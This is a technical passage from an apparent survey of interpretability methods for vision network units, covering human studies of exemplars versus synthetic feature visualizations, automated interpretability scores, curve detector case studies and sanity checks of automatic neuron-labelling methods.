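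They tested 767 units, most of them chosen at random, and showed each one to about 30 people. More than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, gave over 130,000 responses. The researchers kept the 76,000 that passed all the quality checks, which excluded people who failed the practice trials or the obvious trials mixed in with the real ones. This filtering makes the data cleaner, but it is another reason to treat the scores as a best case.

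With exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, which was almost ten years old by then, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were slightly harder. More accurate classifiers were not easier to interpret. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, the smallest they considered important in practice, so it could have missed smaller effects of network size or training data.

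Synthetic images were less helpful than exemplars for every network on which the researchers tested both. They didn't test synthetic images on the vision transformers because they knew of no method they trusted for making them. Synthetic images came closest to succeeding with the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. People did significantly better with its synthetic images than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50, presumably because the optimization finds fewer meaningless patterns that excite the units, but exemplars were still far more helpful.

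This comparison could be unfair to the newer networks, since researchers had developed the method for making synthetic images mainly on Inception-V1. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore set the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit, and required every set of images to activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. They could not retune everything, so Inception-V1 may still have had some advantage with synthetic images, but that can't explain its good result with exemplars.

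Answers that participants rated as confident were more often correct than hesitant ones for almost all the networks when the images were exemplars, but for two networks at most when they were synthetic. People therefore have little reason to trust their feeling that they understand a synthetic image.

### Resemblance or cause?

Exemplars have an advantage in this task because they come from the same ranked list of photographs as the strong query image, so they tend to resemble it in many ways unrelated to what causes the activation. For example, the exemplars for a unit that responds to feathers mostly show birds, with beaks, claws and blue sky as well as feathers. If the strong query image also shows a bird, a participant can choose it without knowing which of these features matters. The same participant might wrongly reject a feather boa. Synthetic images leave out the beak and the sky,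 at least in theory, but the task's scoring does not reflect this.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the point of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural images, so these are the right images to test on. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict activations, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the feathers or the sky in an image caused the activation. Identifying the cause was the main argument for using synthetic images.

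In a 2021 study, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues addressed this directly. Each trial showed two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit, each with a square covering a different part, much as in Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion test. The researchers had tried every position for the square and used the one that lowered the activation most in one copy and the one that left it highest in the other. The participant had to say which copy activated the unit more. For the feather unit, this means knowing whether covering the wing or the sky lowers the activation more.

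The experiment covered 18 units of Inception-V1. It had five groups of 50 people, and each group saw one kind of reference:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Nine exemplars | 66–67% |
| Five exemplars and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Nine exemplars, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

(The paper gives only a range for the three middle rows, and its abstract gives 68% for synthetic images.)

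The four groups with references did not differ significantly, but all did better than the group without references. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By that measure, each of the four kinds of reference had a utility of six or seven points.

These scores may overstate how much the references help. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that, without any references, always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible would give 63%, as would always choosing the copy in which the square hides the more uniform area. Participants with the best references scored only four points higher. Lack of effort probably does not explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants.

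These results support half of the objection. Both copies come from the same photograph, so general resemblance no longer reveals the answer, and exemplars no longer help people more than synthetic images do. One would expect this if exemplars had done better in the earlier task largely because they looked like the query image. But if synthetic images isolate the cause of an activation, they should have helped more than exemplars here, and they did not.

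People predicted activations no better with blurred exemplars than with ordinary ones. Blurred exemplars show which part of each photograph matters most to the unit, so irrelevant details such as beaks and skies should no longer mislead people. Either people couldn't apply what they saw to a new photograph, or the task left little room for improvement.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation, and in some trials they differed very little. The square's sides were also 40% as long as the photograph's, so it covered 16% of the area and would often hide feathers and beak together. In such a trial, knowing precisely what causes the activation does not help much. The margins of error were around four points, so the experiment could also have missed a small advantage for synthetic images.

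A covered photograph might also be so unusual that the network processes it differently. To check this, the researchers compared the network's top five predictions before and after covering part of each photograph. The predictions overlapped for 97.8% of the images. This is a lenient test, since the rest of the photograph is unchanged.

The result may also depend on how the synthetic images were made, since MACO did better than the Fourier method in a similar test by Fel and colleagues. But that test used only output neurons, while the 18 units here came from intermediate layers.

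For now, exemplars are better than synthetic feature visualizations for predicting which photographs activate a unit, but neither reliably shows what in a photograph causes the activation. To test a possible cause, anyone with access to the network can cover that part of the photograph and measure how the activation changes.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception-V1 with people would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), therefore replaced the participants with a program that answers the same trials by comparing images.

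The program uses DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look and whose developers trained it to match people's judgements. For each query image q and set of references E, it computes the average similarity s(q, E). It then estimates the probability of a correct answer as

p = σ(α · [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))]),

where + marks strong images and − weak ones, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and α controls how confident the program is. The average of p over 20 trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

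Suppose the strong query image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the weak query image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The bracket is then 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. The paper gives α as 0.16, and the program presumably divides the bracket by it, which gives p = σ(0.4/0.16) = σ(2.5) = 0.92. If the formula multiplied by α instead, no score could exceed about 0.65, because DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1 and the bracket is therefore at most 4. The paper reports averages of 0.99.

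The researchers set α using 5% of the units from the 2023 study and compared the scores with people's accuracy. The correlation across individual units was 0.80, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by random variation in people's answers. The correlation between the averages for whole networks was 0.98.

They also tested whether the score could predict how well people would do on new units. In Inception-V1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units, leaving out any that people had already seen, and tested 236 new participants. People did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. This is strong evidence that the score measures what the original task measures. This check was needed because *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) found that other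 automatic measures of explanation quality did not reflect what matters to people.

The program has no access to the network and no information about what causes an activation. It only compares how similar the query images are to each set of references, and this is enough to predict how well people do on each unit. People may use other strategies, but they can do well in this task without knowing the cause. A high score therefore means that a unit's most extreme photographs look alike, which is useful to know but falls short of understanding the unit. The score also relies on the extreme query images of the original task, so it provides little information about moderate activations.

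Without the need for human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units from 835 vision models. They found that models with higher classification accuracy tend to have less interpretable units, and they saw the same pattern while a model was training. The lower scores of ConvNeXt and the vision transformers in the 2023 study were consistent with this. One possible reason is that accurate models use features shared by photographs that otherwise look different, which would lower the score even if each unit responded to a single feature.

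*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate measures for some of these properties. "Clarity" is how easy it is to see a common theme in a unit's exemplars, and "polysemanticity" is whether they show several distinct things. The paper describes user studies that compare these measures with people's judgements of the exemplars. This comparison doesn't test whether the exemplars help people predict the unit's activation on a new image.

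## Whether synthetic images are processed like natural ones

People predict activations less accurately from synthetic images than from exemplars, perhaps partly because networks process the two kinds of image differently. A synthetic image could excite a unit through activation patterns in earlier layers that photographs rarely produce. Even a clear synthetic image would then be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues devised a sanity check for this problem, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for saliency maps.

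### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of cats have paws and whiskers in common, so they should activate some of the same units on the way to the "cat" score. A good synthetic image for "cat" should activate those units too. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on output neurons of Inception-V1, where nobody disputes which class each neuron stands for, using synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues. In every layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair:

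- two photographs of the same class, which is the most similarity one could expect from a synthetic image
- two photographs of different classes, which is the baseline for unrelated images
- a photograph and a synthetic image for its class

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which uses the order of the activations and ignores their size. If no two activations are equal, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

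where n is the number of activations and d is the difference between an activation's ranks on the two images. Here is a toy layer with five units, in which each image is compared with the first photograph:

| Unit | Cat photograph | Another cat | Aeroplane | Synthetic "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 9 | 40 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
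| Correlation with the first photograph | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Geirhos and colleagues rescaled the results so that photographs of different classes score 0 and photographs of the same class score 1. In the toy layer, the synthetic image scores (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.14, so it is barely closer to the cat than the aeroplane is.

Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and comparing all the validation photographs at every layer would have taken about 1,800 years. The researchers therefore picked ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and compared a sample of the image pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

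In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0, meaning that a photograph's activations were about as similar to those of a synthetic image for its own class as to those of a random photograph from another class. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Some of the rise is probably unavoidable, because the program optimized each image to raise a score that the network computes from its last layers.

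Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a synthetic image could differ harmlessly from photographs in its edges and textures. But networks also process the two kinds of image differently in layers whose units, according to Olah and colleagues, respond to parts of objects, and a picture of a class should get those parts right.

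### What else could cause the mismatch

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly by recalculating both baselines with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same classes, and NINCO has only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Even in NINCO, photographs of the same class resembled each other much more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So a moderate change in the kind of photograph isn't enough to explain the result. However, synthetic images may simply be much further from anything in the training data than NINCO's photographs are.

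Differences in layout may also lower the correlation between synthetic and natural images. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 activations, which is 64 feature maps of 112 by 112, so the correlation compares activations position by position. Photographs tend to have one main object near the middle, while synthetic images often repeat a pattern across the whole frame. Two images could activate the same feature maps in different places and have a low correlation. Averaging each feature map before comparing would separate differences in layout from differences in which feature maps are active.

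This check is also in tension with the main argument for synthetic images, which is that they leave out whatever merely accompanies the cause of an activation. Two photographs of tench may produce similar activations partly because both show hands. A synthetic image without hands would lose that part of the similarity, even if the network ignored hands when scoring the class. Geirhos and colleagues list the opposite error among their limitations. A synthetic image of realistic cows on grass would pass the check but mislead people about a unit that responds only to grass. Exemplars pass automatically because they are photographs, and they can mislead in the same way.

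These objections weaken the conclusion, but they don't fully explain scores near 0. An image that contained the features the network normally uses for a class should score higher in the middle layers than a photograph of an unrelated class, even without the usual background. The result is good evidence against assuming that these class pictures show the features the network normally uses. It is weaker evidence about hidden units, because the check covered only output neurons of one network. This is particularly true of units near the input, since a signal passes through fewer layers to reach them and has less opportunity to take an unusual route.

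### Methods that keep the image close to photographs

*Feature Accentuation* addresses the problem directly. The program starts from a photograph x₀ and looks for the image x that maximizes

a(x) − λ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x₀)‖,

where f_l(x) is the list of activations in an early layer. The penalty grows as the network's response to the new image departs from its response to the photograph. The paper repeats the check of Geirhos and colleagues with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation and finds that ordinary synthetic images again fail, while its own images follow paths similar to those of photographs. With a moderate λ, they were on average even closer to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. With λ at zero, the image drifted away from natural paths.

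This is a real improvement, though the check favors the method, which starts from a natural image and penalizes changes in the activations that the check measures. Passing the check also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. When the researchers raised the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph, the picture gained features of a bus, although the network had found nothing bus-like in the original. They therefore recommend fading out areas of the picture that a saliency map marks as unimportant to the unit in the original photograph.

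*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the distribution of activations in several layers to that of real reference images, instead of maximizing an activation. Suppose a feature map has activations of 5, 1 and 3 on the synthetic image, and 2, 8 and 4 on a reference image. The program sorts both lists and pairs them by rank, so it pushes the 5 toward 8, the 3 toward 4 and the 1 toward 2. If a pattern repeats across the synthetic image but not across the reference images, it produces too many high activations, so the program removes it.

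ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of their class pictures, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, which had no part in making the pictures, recognized 66.6% of theirs, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. (Fel and colleagues had reported much better recognition for MACO, so the size of this gap probably depends on the settings.)

However, a recognizable image doesn't establish what a unit responds to. For a class neuron, the reference images are random photographs of the class, so a synthetic image of a cow may also include the grass that often appears in cow photographs. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Their main evaluation uses recognition, realism and people's ratings. A layer-by-layer comparison with natural images would be a useful addition. Matching sorted activations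 should improve the score on such a comparison but wouldn't guarantee a good one, because sorting discards the activations' positions.

Other methods use an image generator. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion produce an image that activates the chosen neurons. The images look realistic, but the method can only find what a prompt can describe, and the generator determines the remaining details.

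### What a maximum reveals about the other values

Even if a network processed a synthetic image exactly like a photograph, the image would only show where a unit's activation peaks. Take three functions on the interval from 0 to 1:

| x | f(x) = x | g(x) = x¹⁰ | h(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.107 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

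All three have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so someone who knows only these two points can't tell the functions apart. Any value they predict at 0.5 will be wrong by at least 0.499 for either g or h.

Geirhos and colleagues turned this into theorems. They assume that a visualization provides the inputs with the lowest and highest activation, along with those two activations, f_min and f_max. A person uses a rule to predict the activation for every other input. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. By the first theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any network function and any rule, there is another network function with the same visualization for which the rule is wrong by at least that much on some input. By the second theorem, no rule can even guarantee a correct answer about whether an activation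 is closer to the maximum or the minimum. At 0.8, for example, f is closer to its maximum and g to its minimum.

They then asked what else a person would have to know about the function:

| What is known about the function | Can a rule always predict its values? | Can a rule always tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
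| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Assuming that a function only rises, or that it is convex, doesn't help, because f and g both fit. A limit on steepness can help. Near 1, g has a slope of 10. If no slope could exceed 1, only f could rise from 0 to 1 over the available distance. Ordinary networks are far from such a limit, because tiny changes to an image can change their output greatly. Networks trained to resist such changes should come closer, which fits the finding that people did better with the synthetic images of an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

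The row about weighted sums is consistent with the earlier example in which activation maximization recovered a linear unit's filter, because that example used a penalty. Without one, the units x₁ and 1 − x₂ can both have their maximum at (1, 0) and their minimum at (0, 1), although at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. With the ‖x‖² penalty and λ = 0.5, the best image is (1, 0) for the first unit and (0, 0) for the second, which distinguishes them. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularization can make such units predictable, but this doesn't imply that it would do the same for a deep unit with many ReLUs below it.

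The theorems describe the worst case. They prove that a misleading function always exists, but don't establish how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, and point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. People can predict activations from synthetic images better than chance, which suggests that trained units are less misleading than the worst case. But this ability almost disappeared when the photographs produced less extreme activations, as one would expect if a unit's peak activation reveals little about the rest of its range.

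If simpler functions are easier to predict, units that are closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units by measuring how much the gradient turned from one optimization step to the next. People made better predictions for units whose gradient turned less at the start (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, did not correlate with people's predictions (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

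Another response to the theorems is to show more than the peak. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a sample of images from the distribution

q(x) = p(x)e^(βs(x)) / Z,

where p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is the activation, β sets how strongly the activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three kinds of image:

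| Activation | Share of natural images | Share of sample, β = 1 | Share of sample, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 74% | 13% |
| 1 | 9% | 20% | 27% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% | 60% |

Activation maximization would show only the last kind. The sample also includes images with moderate activations, and raising β gradually shifts it towards strong ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that, of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to the natural images in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Taking every image above a cutoff, as with exemplars, gives a distribution further from them. It also tends to pick images that only just pass the cutoff, so a small change to the cutoff can replace many of them.

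Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to approximate the distribution of natural images, so it is again hard to tell the unit's contribution from the generator's. They tested the method on features that a method related to the sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, so it is still unclear how useful it is for the units of a classic CNN.

### Ten curve detectors and several kinds of evidence

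A defender of feature visualization can accept much of this criticism. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method would never be completely satisfactory by itself, and presented it as one building block among several. Geirhos and colleagues also call feature visualizations useful. They recommend them for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and always together with other methods such as exemplars. (They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations no longer match its behaviour, which is a further reason for outside auditors not to rely on them.)

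The best example of such a combination is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a study of ten units in Inception-V1 that seem to detect curves at different angles. The units are in "mixed3b", the second of the network's nine main blocks. The synthetic images for these units always showed curves, even with a diversity term. Because a unit might still behave differently at lower activations, the researchers looked at photographs from the whole range of activations for one unit, number 379.

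The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the synthetic image, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Photographs with values near zero before the ReLU mostly had straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative values came from curves facing a very different direction. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The groups largely corresponded to different levels of activation.

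The match was much less clear among weak activations, which are far more common. To judge how much these matter, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs. If a unit outputs 10 on 9% of images, 90 on 1% and 0 on the rest, the rare strong activations account for half of its average. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's activity. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images.

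That is a lot to attribute to error. To support this explanation, they visualize the lower units that had activated unit 379 and show that many images labelled "unrelated" contain faint curves. But these visualizations are also synthetic images, and they would show a curve even if the lower units had responded to something else by mistake.

Drawn shapes avoid this problem because the researchers know exactly what each drawing contains. They varied the orientation and curvature of simple curves and found that the best ones raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour and filling made little difference. Drawings with sharp angles excited the units less than curves did, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. This is good evidence that the units respond to curvature and not just to lines in a particular orientation. Barely visible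 changes to a curve could also shift the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the synthetic images had not revealed.

The final line of evidence comes from the weights. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes how researchers worked out the curve-detection algorithm from Inception-V1's weights and then hand-built a small network that uses the same ideas. Its units responded to drawn curves of various angles and curvatures roughly as the original units did.

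This combination answers the theoretical objection fairly well for these ten units. The photographs and drawings supply values between the extremes, like measuring f and g at 0.5 instead of guessing. The curve in the synthetic image is also unlikely to be an artefact, since photographs and drawings that no program had optimized gave the same result.

Cammarata and colleagues argue that they are unlikely to have missed anything big if all their methods support the same conclusion. This argument is stronger when the methods fail for different reasons. Three methods that each wrongly support a hypothesis one time in five will all do so less than 1% of the time if they fail independently, but 20% of the time if they always fail together. Drawings and photographs have quite different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two kinds of synthetic image.

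The methods can correct each other. Unit 406 in a later layer, "mixed4a", appeared to detect upward curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Exemplars showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also checks diverse synthetic images against exemplars, in its case for units that respond to fine texture next to smooth texture. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) extends this practice to features from sparse autoencoders. It uses exemplars to show how a feature behaves on real images, synthetic images to isolate what makes it respond, and drawn curves to test the curve detectors.

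Cammarata and colleagues expected their study of the curve detectors to take a week, but it took months. They say that synthetic images and exemplars usually reveal a unit's main function at a glance, and that the later work confirmed their first impression of the curve detectors. But they had chosen these units partly because curves are easy to draw and because the units are only a few layers from the pixels. Drawing a controlled series of images or following the weights back to the input would be much harder for a unit that responds to dog faces.

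## Attaching words to units and checking them

People who study a unit's synthetic images or exemplars usually name the unit, for example "curve detector". Cammarata and colleagues spent months checking the names of ten units, and Inception-V1 has roughly 7,000. Researchers have therefore written programs that label units automatically, and some have also tested how reliable these labels are.

### Network Dissection: overlap with labelled pixels

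Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each unit as if its job were to mark one kind of thing in a picture. They assembled Broden, a dataset with labels for about 1,200 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes. Most of these labels apply to individual pixels. The method has four steps:

1. Record the unit's feature map for every image and find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed.
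2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
3. Compare the marked pixels M with the pixels L that carry a concept's label, using intersection over union: IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, totalled over the dataset.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, if that exceeds 0.04.

Suppose the dataset has 10,000 pixels and the unit marks 50 of them:

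| Concept | Labelled pixels | Labelled and marked | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 100 | 30 | 30 / (50 + 100 − 30) = 0.25 |
| Bedroom | 2,000 | 45 | 45 / (50 + 2,000 − 45) = 0.02 |

"Bedroom" covers more of the marked pixels, but it loses because most bedroom pixels don't activate the unit.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. In this example, an overlap of six pixels would give "lamp" an IoU of 6/144 = 0.042, so the unit could count as a lamp detector even though 44 of its 50 marked pixels lie outside any lamp. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This justifies using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't justify trusting any particular label.

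People on Mechanical Turk also judged whether each label described most of a unit's 15 most strongly activating image patches. The network was an AlexNet trained to recognize places, and the comparison covered only units with a human-written description that people had already accepted. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because the method can only find concepts that are in the Broden dataset, which has few words for simple patterns.

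Another experiment tested whether words should be attached to single units. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The next layer could undo the mixing exactly, so the network would lose no accuracy, but the number of distinct concepts with a match fell by 80%. Single units therefore match words much better than random mixtures do, although the network's accuracy does not depend on this match.

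### CLIP-Dissect and MAIA

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) removed the need for labelled pixels by using CLIP to score how well each word in a list fits each image in a collection. The method then records a unit's average activation on each image and picks the word whose scores best match those activations. The list can contain any words, but someone has to supply it.

MAIA, introduced by Rott Shaham and colleagues in 2024, instead gives the task to a language model that can look at images and run experiments. MAIA originally used a version of GPT-4 with vision, according to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), which builds on MAIA. The model can retrieve a unit's exemplars, generate images from a description, edit images and measure the unit's activation on the results. For example, if the exemplars all show men in bow ties, it can remove the tie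 from one picture and put a tie on a dog in another. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a MAIA agent to label units, and asks it to finish after 25 rounds with a description and a short label.

### LINE: improving a label by trial and error

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, replaced the free choice of experiments with a fixed loop. The program starts with the names of ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, a small language model is given the labels tried so far with their scores and generates a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them is the new label's score. After the last round, the language model generates a more general label from the best three, and the program keeps the highest-scoring label.

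For one unit, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop produced "weightlifting". On average, the language model supplied the winning label for 25% of units, and a fixed list of class names would have missed those labels.

The main test uses newly generated images and is scored by AUC, the probability that an image of the label activates the unit more than a control image does, so 0.5 is chance. A second test uses ordinary photographs and measures the correlation between the unit's activations and how well each photograph fits the label, as scored by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The sample includes 100 units from each network.

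| Method | AUC, six networks | Correlation, six networks | Correlation, four ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 | 0.058 |

(INVERT chooses labels from an annotated dataset, and Describe-and-Dissect summarizes captions of image crops. The last column averages the published results for the four ResNets.)

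The AUC test favours LINE because LINE itself searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the unit, using the same generator as the test. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed above the other methods'.

They added the correlation test because it needs no generated images, and LINE came first overall. However, Describe-and-Dissect did slightly better than LINE on the ResNets, and a bug affected its results on the two transformers. All the correlations are tiny. A correlation of 0.047 accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in a unit's activation. SigLIP's noisy outputs lower the correlations, but the result is still much weaker than an AUC of 0.95. LINE finds labels whose generated images activate a unit, but those labels predict very little about the unit's activation on ordinary photographs.

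The most direct check was to edit the labelled object out of real photographs and measure the activation again. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the corresponding unit's activation close to zero. The editing program sometimes failed to remove the object or damaged the rest of the picture, so a test could fail because of either a wrong label or a bad edit.

### Select, Hypothesize and Verify: discarding labels that fail

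In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) exclude units with no clear preference by keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times the median. For each remaining unit, they take the 20 images that activate it most strongly and crop them to the active region. They then cluster the crops so that a polysemantic unit can receive several labels. CLIP picks two labels from a list for each cluster.

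One way to verify a label is to generate images of it and compute the activation rate, the share of these images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of real photographs do. One unit in a ResNet-18 had two candidate labels, both derived from images that activated it strongly. "Curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, so the beards were probably just a feature the dogs in those images shared.

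For the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' labels had an average activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect. Much of this lead comes from discarding every label that scores below the initial average and then averaging the rest. If four labels have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, this raises the average from 0.6 to 0.85 without improving any label. They also report an average of 72.87% without the verification step, which is a fairer comparison, though it still benefits from leaving out the difficult units. Discarding bad labels is useful in practice because a missing label is better than a wrong one, but a fair report would also state how many units end up without a label.

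The check also depends on the image generator. On a network trained on satellite images, the average rate fell to 75.45%, and CLIP-Dissect's rate fell to 43.16%. The generated images looked quite different from real satellite images, so some correct labels may have failed the check.

### Scores that can't tell a right label from a wrong one

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates another weakness of the activation rate with the example of a unit that responds to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Here, recall is the share of activating images that fit the label, and precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit.

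| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the right label for a unit is "pet", only IoU identifies it, because recall scores "animal", which is too general, just as high, and precision does the same for "dog", which is too specific.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks, inspired by those of Adebayo and colleagues for saliency maps. The first removes a correct label from a random half of the inputs it applies to. The second adds the label to random inputs until it applies to twice as many. Either change makes the label worse, so a good metric should give it a lower score. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in each test.

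Only five of 18 metrics passed: IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score and AUPRC (the last two combine precision and recall). Adding labels never lowered recall, and it lowered AUC for only 59% of units. Most failures come from rare concepts. If a unit responds to one photograph in 1,000, a perfect label has 100% accuracy, and a label that misses half of the photographs the unit responds to still has 99.95%.

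These results weaken some of the evidence for automatic labels. Raters who look at exemplars and judge whether a label fits are measuring recall, so they could accept "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs. Network Dissection's human check has this weakness, though its IoU score passes both tests. Tests on generated images have the opposite bias. Their activation rate is a form of precision, so a unit that responds to all dogs would get a perfect rate for "black poodle". LINE's score has the same bias, which may be why its final, more general label seldom wins.

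A metric can fail a check and still be useful. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each metric ranks correct labels above incorrect ones for units with known functions, mostly output neurons. On a scale from 0 to 1, correlation scored 0.88 and recall 0.67. Precision scored 0.80, almost as high as IoU at 0.81. The wrong labels in this test were mostly other classes, which are rarely narrower versions of the right one.

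### Labels that change with the images

Even a good metric only estimates how well a label fits, because it uses a limited set of images. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), the researchers calculated how large the error can be. For accuracy, with n randomly drawn images and |C| candidate labels, every estimate is within

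r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023. The chosen label's true accuracy is therefore at most 2r, or 0.046, below that of the best label.

This means little for a selective unit. If the unit is active on 1% of images, any label that applies to 1% of images is at least 98% accurate, even if the unit is never active on an image the label applies to. For IoU, n counts only the images where the unit is active or the label applies. With 100 such images, r rises to 0.23, which is too large to distinguish most labels.

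Yan and colleagues also measured stability. They drew 100 new datasets from the original images, with replacement, so some images appeared several times and others not at all. They then relabelled each unit using each dataset.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: runs that gave the most common label | Network Dissection: runs that gave the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% |
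| ConvNeXt-B | 53.7% | 27.8% |

A single run of CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 gives a unit a different label from its usual one about a third of the time. Some of these changes are harmless. For example, one unit received the labels "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture" with probing sets of different sizes, and the first two are related.

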